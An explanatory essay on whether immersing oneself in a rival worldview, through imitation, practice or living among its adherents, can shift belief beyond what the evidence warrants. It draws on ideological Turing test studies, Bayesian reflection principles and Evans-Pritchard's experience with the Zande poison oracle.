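# Does immersing oneself in a rival worldview risk unwarranted belief change?

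## What does it mean to immerse oneself in a rival worldview?

Immersion in a rival worldview means deliberately thinking, speaking, acting or living within an outlook one does not hold, in order to understand it. A worldview, such as Catholicism or Marxism, is a connected set of beliefs, concepts and standards of evidence through which a group interprets events. The standing worry is that people who immerse themselves in a worldview may come to believe it for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true.

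In the late 1920s, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa and ran his household by consulting a poison oracle, as his neighbours did. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted to believe in God but could not to begin by doing what believers do, such as taking holy water and going to mass. Today, a newcomer may accept a dinner invitation from a small, committed religious or political community, return the following week, and move in some months later.

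Only Evans-Pritchard fits the definition exactly, since he wanted to understand. Pascal's unbeliever wants to change his beliefs, and the dinner guest may have no plan. But all three do much the same things. If going to mass can produce belief in a man who hopes for it, it might also do so in a man who went only to see what mass was like.

### Degrees of immersion

The mildest form of immersion is sympathetic reading. The reader picks the best authors on the other side and holds back her objections until she has read the whole argument. She can stop whenever she likes, and nobody on the other side knows what she thought of it.

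It is harder to state a view so well that its holders take you for one of them. The economist Bryan Caplan called this the ideological Turing test in a post for Econlib (2011), after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a judge conversing with a machine can reliably tell it from a person. The economist Paul Krugman had claimed in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, while conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan proposed a way to test this. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

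Researchers have since run versions of the test, mostly on paper and without the hour of questioning. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people from opposite sides of three British disputes (Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism). Each wrote three reasons for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the arguments without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it about as much as they agreed, on average, with arguments from their own side. Between 54% and 71% of the imitations passed, depending on the topic. The researchers had first put every argument into the first person and removed disparaging remarks, which helped participants who had insulted the side they were imitating. People who said they spent more time reading about the topic, or discussing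 it with opponents, did no better at imitation, which suggests that hours of exposure are a poor measure of understanding.

American partisans did at least as well. For Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues asked 902 people to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and had half of them lie. Another 746 partisans then tried to pick out the fakes, for money, and did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans faked as well as mild ones. By Experimental History's account, Mike Yeomans got the opposite result in *The straw man effect* (2022), where supporters and opponents of ObamaCare described each other's arguments badly. The topic or the format may explain the difference. Writing a hundred words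 on why one is a Republican is not demanding, and none of these writers had to answer follow-up questions, whereas Caplan's design gave readers an hour to ask them.

Passing shows that a person knows what the other side would say. As Brand and colleagues point out about mimicry in general, it does not show what the person believes. Experimental History retells the clearest case. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, joined the Ku Klux Klan by posing as a white supremacist over the telephone, while a white partner played the part in person. By the end the local chapter wanted Stallworth to run it, though nobody supposes that he had come to share its opinions.

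Arguing for a rival view takes more than imitating the people who hold it, because the advocate has to choose reasons that work and leave out those that don't. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, combined the two tasks. They had 203 students defend either their own side of a divisive issue, such as abortion law, or the opposite side. Some students debated an opponent over anonymous chat, and others only wrote. To win, a student had to persuade the judges both that the argument was the better one and that its author meant it. Students who argued the opposite side moved towards it, or at least towards the middle, and some of the shift remained two to six weeks later. The students whom the judges found most convincing moved no more than the rest, so the quality of the performance probably didn't cause the shift.

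The later result is tentative, partly because only 52 students were in the writing groups. Debaters who defended their own side had also moved slightly towards their opponents' view, and by the follow-up the difference between the two debating groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

A person can go beyond talk and take up a worldview's practices, such as praying, fasting, keeping its calendar or consulting its oracle. These take up time, form habits and give the person experiences that books can't. Someone who also lives in the group relies on people who hold the view for friendship, meals, news and a good reputation, and would lose something by leaving.

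The order is only rough, since a man who marries into a faith can live in it for forty years and never be able to argue for it. In general, though, someone who goes from studying a worldview at a distance to living with its adherents gets more of the evidence that outsiders cannot get, which is the reason for immersion, but also comes under more influences that would be just as strong if the worldview were false.

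### Believing a claim and accepting it

Whether the fieldworker with the oracle has changed his mind depends on what counts as having a belief. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude a person has when they regard something as true. Belief comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks it is as likely to rain as not.

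In his 1992 book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, a passive feeling, from acceptance, an active policy. One of his test cases was whether a jury's verdict declares what the jurors cannot help believing or what they have chosen to accept. A juror may feel fairly sure that the defendant did it but still reason from the premise that he did not, because the admissible evidence falls short.

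William Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, quotes Cohen's definition of acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so, whether or not one feels it to be true. Alston gives the example of a defensive captain in American football who has to position his players before he knows the next play. A run up the middle seems most likely, so the captain accepts that it is coming and lines up his players accordingly. He does not flatly believe it, because he can't be sure what the quarterback will do.

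Acceptance can also depend on context. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it matters just as much. A family planning a new kitchen may take it for granted that the bill will be at the top of the builder's estimate, yet refuse to bet on that figure. Bratman distinguishes this attitude from mere supposition and mere pretence. Stallworth was pretending, because he did not run any part of his own life on the Klan's premises. Evans-Pritchard used the oracle's answers to settle his affairs, which counts as acceptance but leaves open what he believed.

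One can accept a claim for a purpose without believing it, and most advice about immersion relies on this. The advice is to live by a group's rules while among them but keep one's own opinions. Alston's analysis suggests two reasons why this is harder than it sounds.

Acceptance closely resembles belief. On Alston's list, someone who believes a claim tends to affirm it when asked, draw conclusions from it, use it as a premise, act on it, and be surprised if it turns out false. The believer also tends to feel that the claim is true when considering it. Acceptance brings all of these tendencies except that feeling. A visitor who has lived by the oracle for a year therefore behaves much as a believer does, and to find out whether he has come to believe, he has to consider the claim and notice whether it feels true. His credence can also rise gradually from 0.2 to 0.4 without any change in his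 conduct, because he was already acting as if the claim were true.

The other reason is that acceptance is voluntary and belief, on Alston's account, is not. Nobody can decide to believe that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts. But people can affect their beliefs indirectly, for instance by choosing which considerations they expose themselves to, as a visitor does by going to live with a group. The visitor can also choose which premises to reason from there, but not what will seem true after a year.

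### How far evidence should move a credence

To say that a belief has moved too far, one needs some idea of how far it should have moved. The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in the form of odds. A credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4: one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

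where the likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose a community believes that its diet prevents migraine, and a visitor arrives with a credence of 0.2 that it does. She finds a decent clinical trial with a favourable result. She judges that such a trial would have a 60% chance of a favourable result if the diet works and a 10% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so her odds should rise from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, and her credence to 0.6. The members are also kind to her and serve her good dinners. If they would be just as hospitable whether or not the diet worked, the likelihood ratio for their hospitality is 1, and it should not change her credence.

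Caplan wrote in Econlib that a position is more likely to be correct if being able to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement, and less likely if people can explain it properly and still disagree. His example was free trade. This works only if learning to explain a view wins people over more often when the view is true than when it is false. Perhaps it does in economics. But if preparing a case tends to win people over to whichever case they prepare, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 and their agreement is very weak evidence. In the experiment by Gamba and colleagues, the students who argued the opposite side moved towards a position that the researchers had picked for them. That is a reason to suspect such an effect but not proof of it, since people on both sides of an issue may start out too confident and have good reason to move to the middle once they have thought about the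 other case.

A worldview includes standards of evidence, so its holders may disagree with outsiders about the likelihoods that go into the calculation, a complication that simple examples hide. The visitor and her hosts could read the same trial, or watch the same oracle give the same answer, and arrive at different likelihood ratios. A long stay can change both her credence and which ratios seem natural to her, and the change in ratios is much harder to notice.

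### Four ways it can end

The migraine example is enough to separate the possible results of a visit. In each case the visitor arrives with a credence of 0.2.

| Outcome | What she met that bears on the diet | Credence on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding without change | Nothing; she learned what the members think and enjoyed their company | 0.2 |
| Warranted change | The favourable trial | 0.6 |
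| Unwarranted change | Nothing, as above | 0.6 |
| Unwarranted resistance | The favourable trial | 0.2 |

Real visits are less clear-cut, and a person can change her belief in the right direction but by too much. Whether the change is warranted depends on the evidence she gained, not on whether the diet works. The visitor who moved to 0.6 was reasonable even if the trial result was a fluke that misled her.

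Unwarranted resistance deserves as much attention as unwarranted change, which is the focus of most anxiety about immersion, if only because the two errors in the table are the same size, with one 0.4 too high and the other 0.4 too low. Their practical consequences can differ greatly. Someone who joins a demanding group on bad grounds may lose money and friends, while someone who dismisses a good trial may merely go on having headaches. With a graver claim, resistance could easily do more harm, for example if a person dismisses a sound warning because of the other ideas or people associated with it.

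Resistance is also the harder error to catch. A convert can see that her views have changed, and her old friends will tell her so. A visitor who ignored good evidence has the same opinions as before, and her old friends agree with her. To her, this can feel just like understanding the rival worldview without being changed by it. Someone whose only aim is to avoid recruitment can succeed by never changing her mind about anything, but that would make the immersion pointless.

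The same ambiguity affects experiments. A study that records only how much people's beliefs changed cannot separate warranted from unwarranted change, and people whose beliefs stayed the same may have encountered no good reason to change them or may have ignored one. In the study by Gamba and colleagues, students spent 25 minutes preparing to argue for a position they did not hold, and some of them may have encountered a good argument for it for the first time. To know whether their beliefs changed too much, we would need to know what they learned and how much it should have changed their beliefs.

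## When is a change of belief unwarranted?

Nobody has all of that information for a real visit. But a visitor can run a simpler check beforehand, because she often has a fair idea of how the visit will affect her. If she expects to come back more convinced than she is now, she should ask why she isn't more convinced already.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into a rule, which he called Reflection, in "Belief and the Will" (1984). Under Reflection, a person's present credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who is sure that she will have a credence of 0.7 tomorrow should have it today. A person who obeys Reflection can still read books in order to change her mind, and can change it as much as she likes, as long as she can't predict which way, on average, she will move.

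### Why Bayesians obey Reflection

Reflection follows from Bayes' rule, as the visitor who read a trial of the migraine diet can show. Her credence was 0.2. Before she opens the report, she thinks a favourable result has a 20% chance: 12% that the diet works and the trial shows it (0.2 × 0.6), plus 8% that the diet does nothing and the trial misleads her (0.8 × 0.1). A favourable result would raise her credence to 0.6, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.1. The average is

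0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.20

which is where she started. She has a small chance of a large rise and a large chance of a small fall, and they cancel.

The same thing happens with any claim and any evidence. Let A be the claim, and let B1 to Bn be all the different things she might learn, exactly one of which is true. By the ordinary laws of probability,

P(A) = P(B1) × P(A given B1) + ... + P(Bn) × P(A given Bn)

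Someone who follows Bayes' rule and learns B1 will adopt P(A given B1) as her new credence. The right-hand side is therefore the average of her possible future credences, and the left-hand side is her current credence.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) proved that, given a few idealisations, a person must obey the Reflection principle if she is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever she takes herself to have learned will be true. Briggs calls this restricted version of the principle Qualified Reflection. Most of the trouble with immersion comes from people who can't honestly meet these conditions.

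### A forecast that doesn't balance

Suppose an outsider gives a community's central claim a credence of 0.10. She expects that a year among its members will leave her at 0.30 with probability 0.8 and at 0.05 with probability 0.2. Her average future credence is

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

If she trusts her future self, her current credence of 0.10 is too low, and she should raise it to 0.25 now. If she doesn't, she has to treat the expected increase of 0.15 as drift, meaning movement that she foresees but does not expect her evidence to justify. To keep her credence at 0.10 and also trust whichever credence she ends up with, she would have to think that her probability of ending up at 0.30 was only 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

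Moving now is sometimes right. She may expect to reach 0.30 because careful people who read the community's technical literature usually come away impressed, and she thinks they read it well. In that case she already has some evidence about what the literature contains. Briggs takes a similar view of Luc Bovens's case of a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a breakthrough. The scientist knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs concludes that if the scientist really expects her later doubts to rest on true evidence that doesn't mislead her, she should have them today. This conclusion is awkward because expecting contrary evidence seems different from having it, which is why the case looks like a counterexample to Reflection.

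If she treats the surplus as drift, she needs to know how much to discount. Briggs's formula for this, Distorted Reflection, is

P(A given that my later credence is r) = r − D

where D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence will then support. Say the outsider trusts the 0.05, because she thinks only a real disappointment could bring her down that far. For her overall credence to be 0.10, her credence on the supposition that she comes back at 0.30 must be 0.1125 (0.8 × 0.1125 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10). D is then about 0.19. By her own present lights, the evidence would justify a rise of little more than 0.01, and the rest of the climb to 0.30 would be drift.

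Van Fraassen defended Reflection in 1984 with a Dutch book argument, in which a bookmaker uses a person's own odds to make her lose money whatever happens. The argument also applies to the outsider.

- Before she leaves, a bookmaker pays her £11.25 for a ticket worth £100 if the community's claim is true. They cancel the sale unless she comes back at 0.30.
- They also make a side bet. He pays her £3.75 if she comes back at 0.30, and she pays him £15 if she doesn't. She thinks this is fair, since the first has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2.
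- If she does come back at 0.30, she now thinks the ticket is worth £30, and he sells it back to her at that price.

If she comes back at 0.30, he makes £18.75 on the ticket and loses £3.75 on the side bet. If she doesn't, he collects £15. Either way she loses £15, which is her surplus of 0.15 multiplied by the £100 at stake.

Philosophers disagree about what the loss proves. David Christensen compared holding one credence today and another tomorrow to two people disagreeing, which involves no inconsistency. Briggs objects that a person can't plan or reason unless her earlier and later selves are more consistent with each other than two strangers are. Still, Briggs thinks this particular bet reveals only self-doubt, since the outsider loses because she suspects she will reason badly, and she may well be right. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) supports Briggs on a technical point.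 Without dubious assumptions about infallibility, someone who violates Reflection but still updates by Bayes' rule faces no sure loss, whereas someone who follows a different updating rule does.

An outsider is not irrational for admitting that a year among people whose company she enjoys may sway her. Her mistake would be to expect her beliefs to shift more than the evidence justifies and still plan to accept whatever she believes at the end of the year.

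### Drugs, lost memories and eloquent magicians

The best-known exception to the reflection principle comes from Christensen, who imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tonight can predict tomorrow's credence exactly, but she obviously shouldn't adopt it today. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would derange him. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the principle to be about learning, or about favourable changes of opinion in general, which would exclude cases like the drug and the sirens.

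Forgetting is a less obvious exception. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti about one night in ten, so his later credence that he had it tonight will be 0.10. He should not lower his credence now to match, because he can see the plate in front of him. A long stay in a community can similarly make someone forget her objections to its doctrine. After five years, a member may remember that she had doubts but not what they were, and her confidence then rises because she has lost evidence.

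Immersion often involves an impressive teacher, which makes Patrick Maher's example closer to immersion than a drug is. Persi, a magician, tells you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely either way. Briggs calculates that if he is going to convince you it landed heads, your credence in heads should now be 0.95, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guesses correctly. That is only 0.05 below the certainty you will have after hearing him. Persi is a very good source, even though he would be just as persuasive if he were wrong. A visitor who fears a charismatic teacher should therefore ask how often such teachers are right, because charisma accounts only for the gap between the credence she will have and the one she ought to have.

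All these cases assume that belief should follow the evidence. Schwarz (2025) disputes this in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, arguing that Hume was wrong to say that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. If Schwarz is right, some changes of belief that the evidence does not support may be rational. They would still be unwarranted in the sense that matters in the migraine diet case, where the visitor wants to know whether she has learned anything about migraines.

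### Can a predictable shift be rational?

Drugs and forgetting are plainly defects. Dorst raises a more serious challenge in *Rational Polarization*, arguing that someone can reason well throughout and still foresee which way her beliefs will change. He attributes this to ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that should leave a person unsure how to respond to it.

He illustrates this with a word puzzle. Haley knows that someone has tossed a fair coin and that she will see a string of letters with some gaps. If the coin landed heads, an English word fits the string, and if it landed tails, no word does. She has seven seconds to find a word. When she finds one, she knows the coin landed heads. When she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is no word or she is missing an obvious one.

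Suppose that when there is a word she finds it half the time. On the standard Bayesian treatment, she has a 1/4 chance of finding one and becoming certain of heads, and a 3/4 chance of finding nothing and dropping to 1/3. The average is 1/2, as Reflection requires. Dorst thinks this leaves something out. A string that conceals a word may look more word-like than one that doesn't, and Haley can be sensitive to the difference without being sure that she has detected it. In his model, if there is a word that she has missed, the rational response is to go up to 2/3, and if there is no word, it is to go down to 1/3. The average is now

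1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 ≈ 0.58

Her credence in each situation is at least as close to the truth as on the standard treatment, and in one it is closer. She should therefore expect the puzzle to make her more accurate. She should also expect her credence in heads to rise, on average.

Dorst argues that Haley can't work out the answer from her own credence. If she finds no word and notices that she is at 2/3, she could infer that there is one only if she were sure that 2/3 was the rational credence. She can't be sure of that, since people often misjudge such strings.

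A related difficulty arises for someone who is unsure of her own credences. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) found that if such a person reliably acts on her credences, she can infer them from her actions. She must then either correct herself, which ends her violation of Reflection, or remain open to some versions of the Dutch book. A violation can last only if she also fails to act reliably on her credences. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether such a person is rational.

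A LessWrong post, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, puts the objection in terms of prices: someone who expects a contract to be worth less to her, on average, a moment from now has no apparent reason to refuse to sell it today for slightly more than that. Dorst can reply that his updates pass the betting tests, because Haley expects to make better decisions using her later credences than her present ones. But this reply works only if she can respond to signs she isn't sure she has seen, which is the point in dispute.

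Dorst also ran an experiment in which some participants saw word puzzles that had a solution if a coin landed heads, and others saw puzzles that had one if it landed tails. Afterwards the "heads" group had an average credence in heads of 57.7%, and the "tails" group 36.3%. To check that weak evidence alone did not explain the gap, he had other participants draw conclusions from coloured marbles taken from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but always clear. Their credences diverged significantly less, so ambiguity probably does make people's beliefs diverge. It is harder to tell from these results whether people were responding well to the ambiguity, because those who gave too little weight to their failure to find a word would also have ended up too confident that there was one.

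Immersion could work the same way. Dorst suggests that his liberal university made him better at spotting evidence that guns don't make people safer, while life in a conservative town made his friend Dan better at spotting evidence that they do. Neither became worse at judging evidence. A visitor to a religious community might likewise learn to recognise the cases that support its teaching before she can recognise the ones that don't.

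Dorst gives a limit on how much drift ambiguity could excuse. If a person ought to trust her future credences as a guide to every decision, and she is 80% sure of ending up at 0.30 or above, then her credence now must be at least 0.8 × 0.30, or 0.24. The outsider's is 0.10, so ambiguity alone can't excuse the rise she forecasts. If she is 80% sure of where she will end up, it could excuse a rise to 0.125 at most.

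Dorst uses a weaker standard, which permits larger shifts. He asks only that each step should improve a person's accuracy on the questions she cares about, and he lets her forget the details between steps. In Dorst's example, Haley forgets each string of letters but keeps the opinion she formed from it. After enough puzzles, she becomes almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads, although she began at 50% and could foresee this change. At every step, she expected the next puzzle to make her more accurate. Dorst concedes that a reader may understandably refuse to accept this result. Even a reader who accepts it has a practical reason for caution, since Haley at the start would not want her final self to bet on her behalf.

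### Passing the test is not enough

A person can satisfy the averaging rule even when every change of belief she foresees would be unwarranted. Suppose a community assigns each visitor to one of five hosts by drawing lots. One host is so charming that every guest ends up with a credence of 0.30 in the community's claim. The other four are so tiresome that their guests end up at 0.05. None of the five knows anything about whether the claim is true. A visitor who starts at 0.10 has an average future credence of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, so she satisfies the rule, even though whichever host she draws will change her credence for no good reason.

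Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described the more ordinary case of a sensible man they call Rational Joe. Joe sometimes overrates his evidence and sometimes underrates it. He has no reason to expect more of one error than the other, so on average he expects his future credence to match his present one, though he may still be wrong on any particular occasion. Briggs regards this match as something of a lucky coincidence.

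Van Fraassen's original formula is stricter than the averaging rule, because it applies to each possible destination separately:

P(A given that my later credence is r) = r

The visitor can apply this test by supposing she has learned only that she will come back with a credence of 0.30, and asking whether she would then give the claim a probability of 0.30. If her later credence will be chosen by drawing lots, she would still give the claim 0.10, so the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.30 would be drift, as would the fall to 0.05.

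Even the strict version of Reflection does little to detect unwarranted resistance to changing one's mind, though it can reveal unwarranted change in a forecast. Someone who has resolved never to change her mind is certain that she will return with a credence of 0.10, and her present credence, supposing that she does, is also 0.10. She therefore satisfies the strict version, though she may have ignored a decisive clinical trial.

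### What a conversion can tell you

A thermometer is useful because its reading depends on the temperature. Similarly, whether a person converts after entering a community can be evidence about the community's claims, provided that her chance of converting depends on whether those claims are true.

If 60% of entrants convert whether the view is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a conversion is no evidence either way. If 60% convert when the view is true and 30% when it is false, the ratio is 2. In that case, someone with a credence of 0.10 in the view, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 2 to 9, or about 0.18, on learning that an entrant like herself has converted. If the entrant does not convert, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.7, and she should drop to about 0.06.

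In this example, a conversion is only weak evidence. A convert usually ends up far above 0.18. If she is at 0.90, the fact that the community won her over can't justify most of her confidence, so something she found there has to justify the rest. Once she has heard the community's arguments, she should judge them directly. The conversion rates are most useful before the visit, when she hasn't heard the arguments, and afterwards as a check on how far to trust her judgement of them.

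Briggs's fuller treatment of the flying drug has the same structure. Here LSQ makes people believe that a god has come down from the clouds and told them they can fly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has slipped you the drug and a 0.1% chance that the god will really appear. If you are convinced tomorrow, the drug is about ten times as likely to be the reason. Your conviction then supports a credence of about 0.09 that the god appeared, and a lower one if the drug was more likely.

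The 30% false-positive rate is the weak point here, because nobody can observe how many people the same community would convert if its doctrines were false. Conversion rates in rival communities are a rough substitute. If three groups with incompatible doctrines each convert 60% of the people who come to stay, then at least two of them are converting people to false doctrines at that rate. A visitor to the third would need a particular reason to think that its converts are different.

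Counting converts also helps less than one might hope. Two friends who convert after the same retreat, with the same speaker and the same singing, are closer to one piece of evidence than two. And people who visit a community may already lean towards it, in which case a high conversion rate partly reflects who chose to visit.

### Oxford, Harvard and irrelevant influences

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. He had no opinion on whether there is a sound distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of the meanings of words ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction, while most at Harvard rejected it. As Dorst tells the story, Cohen could predict when he chose Oxford that he would come to accept it. His choice of school had no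 bearing on whether the distinction was sound, so it was an irrelevant influence on his belief. Many people find, looking back, that something similar has happened to them.

Cohen could have defended his view with arguments, as people with irrelevant influences in their past usually can. But they are troubled that they would have had equally good-sounding arguments for the opposite view if they had gone elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about how much this should trouble them.

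In *You Just Believe That Because...* (2010), Roger White doubts that learning where a belief came from poses any special threat. He thinks that when it does give a reason for doubt, the reason is a familiar one, such as the discovery that equally capable people disagree. On this view, Cohen should worry about whether Harvard's philosophers are as good as Oxford's, and he would have had to worry about this even if he had never thought of going to Harvard.

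Miriam Schoenfield argues in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that one body of evidence can permit more than one reasonable opinion, because reasonable people can weigh it by different standards. Someone who has followed her own standards carefully, and thinks they lead to the truth, need not give up her belief merely because a different upbringing would have given her other standards.

In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Katia Vavova takes a position between scepticism and complacency. She argues that an influence should make a person less confident when it gives her good reason, independent of the belief in dispute, to think that she is mistaken. Cohen would have such a reason if he learned that Oxford tutors had marked students down for doubting the distinction, whatever their arguments. He couldn't dismiss it by replying that the tutors were right about the distinction, since that is the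 belief in dispute.

Dorst raises a difficulty for the permissive answer. He shows that, unless the evidence is ambiguous, a person who can predict the direction in which her opinion will shift may expect the shift to make her less accurate. If such a shift counts as rational because it ends in a permitted opinion, it is hard to say how it differs from motivated reasoning.

This objection seems stronger against someone planning to immerse herself than against someone looking back on her upbringing. A woman raised as a Catholic can't change how she was raised, and she can judge her upbringing only by the standards she has now. Someone considering a year in a rival community can still decide not to go. If she thinks the year will give her new standards that are merely as permissible as her present ones, she has no reason to expect the change to bring her closer to the truth, and by her present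 standards she may well expect the opposite.

Whether a change of belief is warranted also depends on what evidence the new surroundings provided. If Oxford taught Cohen good arguments that Harvard left out, he gained evidence there, though he would have to allow for filtering, since Oxford presumably left out some arguments that Harvard taught. If everyone at both universities knew the same arguments but weighed them differently, his coming to share Oxford's view looks much more like drift.

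### When immersion changes the standards

So far the visitor has judged her future self by her current standards, but a long stay may change those standards too. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is deciding whether to take a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists, who hold that people can choose what to believe. She is 90% sure that she will come to believe in God if she goes. How, if at all, should that expectation affect what she believes now?

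Briggs thinks the answer depends on how the prospective student sees the university. If she thinks it would ruin her judgement, the case resembles LSQ and she should ignore the forecast. If she thinks it would train her to notice evidence that she has been bad at gathering, perhaps of an emotional kind, she should treat her later opinion as better informed and move towards it now. If she expects some of each, such as useful evidence that she will come to overvalue, she should partly discount her later opinion, as with Persi.

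That account makes her options clear, but she can't use it to determine which description is correct. Suppose that members of a religious community say their prayers bring them guidance. By the visitor's present standards, such reports are only 1.1 times as likely if the religion is true as if it is false, so they raise her credence in it from 0.10 to 0.11. After a year, she judges the same reports four times as likely if it is true, and Bayes' rule takes her from the same starting point to 0.31. Her arithmetic is correct both times, but her earlier self would say that the community had made her credulous, while her later self would say that she used to miss the significance of the reports.

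L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) suggests that the visitor may be unable to settle this before she goes. Paul argues that some experiences teach a person things she could not have learned without having them, and also change what she cares about. Becoming a parent is Paul's best-known example. If living in a faith is like that, the visitor can't list in advance everything she might learn, let alone assign probabilities to it, so the derivation of Reflection from Bayes' rule, which requires those probabilities, doesn't apply.

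Helen De Cruz applied Paul's idea to religion in *Religious Conversion, Transformative Experience, and Disagreement* (2018). A convert disagrees with her old friends and with her own former self. The conversion has changed how she judges religious questions, so neither she nor her friends can easily tell whether she is now better placed to judge them. De Cruz draws on Augustine, a convert who wrote to persuade a friend who hadn't converted. She concludes that reasoned argument should be central to how both the convert and her friends decide how much the conversion counts as evidence.

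Sometimes people can check their new standards more directly, by using their old ones. A novice who trains as a wine taster comes to notice differences that she couldn't detect before. She doesn't need a trained palate to find out whether they are real, because somebody can cover the labels and count her correct answers. A community that claims to have learned to see which patients will recover, or which harvests will fail, could take a similar test.

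Claims about God, or about what makes a life go well, rarely allow this, so for those the visitor has to rely on argument. The arguments need premises that she accepted before she went, or could have come to accept by her old standards. Otherwise they will convince only people who have already made the change. Briggs's account is also limited here, because it doesn't allow for an education that gives a student good reason to abandon Bayesian updating. A defender of the community could object that judging the new standards by the old ones begs the question. But the visitor has to decide whether to go while she still holds the old standards, and if she can find nothing in them that favours the change, she should count it as drift in her forecast.

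## Do anthropologists come to believe what the people they study believe?

Anthropologists immerse themselves in other worldviews as part of their work, and some have published accounts of what happened to their beliefs. Their main method is participant observation, in which the researcher lives with a group for months or years, learns its language, joins in its work and rituals, and writes down what she sees. Fiona Bowie, in *Belief or Experience?*, describes how things that made no sense at first gradually come to seem normal. A fieldworker may not realise how much she has changed until she gets home and meets her old ways of thinking again.

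Anthropologists have traditionally expected one another to get close to other people's beliefs without sharing them. A fieldworker who took on the outlook of the people she studied was said, contemptuously, to have "gone native". Edith Turner recalls in *The Reality of Spirits* (1997) that going native used to doom a researcher academically. The charge combines two independent complaints, that the fieldworker can no longer describe the group accurately and that she now believes things that are false. People also make the charge on thin evidence. Simon Coleman, who wrote his doctoral thesis on a conservative evangelical group in Sweden, told Bowie that some people took him for a sympathiser because he hadn't condemned the group.

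### Living by the poison oracle

Evans-Pritchard had no interest in witchcraft when he went to live among the Azande, but it mattered so much to them that he had to take an interest. They consulted their poison oracle by feeding poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died.

In *Some Reminiscences and Reflections on Fieldwork* (1973), Evans-Pritchard recalls students asking whether he had come to accept Zande ideas about witchcraft, and admits that the question is difficult. The Azande talked about witchcraft every day, and nobody can talk intelligently with people about something they find obvious while giving the impression that it is a delusion. Nor would anyone willingly hunt or travel with him until he could produce a verdict from the oracle that witchcraft did not threaten the trip. He therefore had to act as though he trusted the oracle, whatever reservations he had, and he thought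 that "one ends in believing, or half-believing, as one acts."

His answer to the students therefore depended on which culture he was in. Among the Azande, he accepted their notions of witchcraft and "in a kind of way" believed them, but in his own culture he rejected them, and he still did when he wrote.

Much of this sounds like acceptance in Alston's sense, but Evans-Pritchard also says that he had no choice and that acting this way leads to belief. Someone who had merely adopted a policy would have no reason to say either of these things. If he was right, acceptance is unstable, because after long enough the premise starts to feel true.

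He may have meant that he believed in one place and not in the other. People do accept premises in one context and not in another, as Bratman's family did with the builder's estimate, but a credence isn't supposed to vary with context. Suppose he gave witchcraft a credence of 0.4 in his hut and 0.01 in London. He came home with the same notes and memories, so his evidence hadn't changed, and at least one of the two numbers must have been wrong. Or his credence may have hardly moved, and a different explanation came to mind first in each place when something went wrong.

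*Is there a place for faith in anthropology?* (Willerslev and Suhr 2018) quotes Evans-Pritchard's statement, in his 1937 book on the Azande, that witches as the Azande conceive them "clearly cannot exist", but adds that he also reported strange lights outside his hut at night. Whatever he half-believed in the field seems to have faded within ten years of his first trip. That is reassuring for people who immerse themselves temporarily, but less so for those who stay. He also gave his testimony more than thirty years after the book, when he was in his seventies, and may not have remembered exactly how convinced he had been in his twenties.

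Evans-Pritchard wrote that an anthropologist enters another culture and withdraws from it at the same time, and never really becomes a Zande. Joining in involves some pretence, which the hosts do not always appreciate. The fieldworker lives in two worlds of thought whose concepts often can't be reconciled, and becomes, at least for a time, a "double marginal man", alienated from both.

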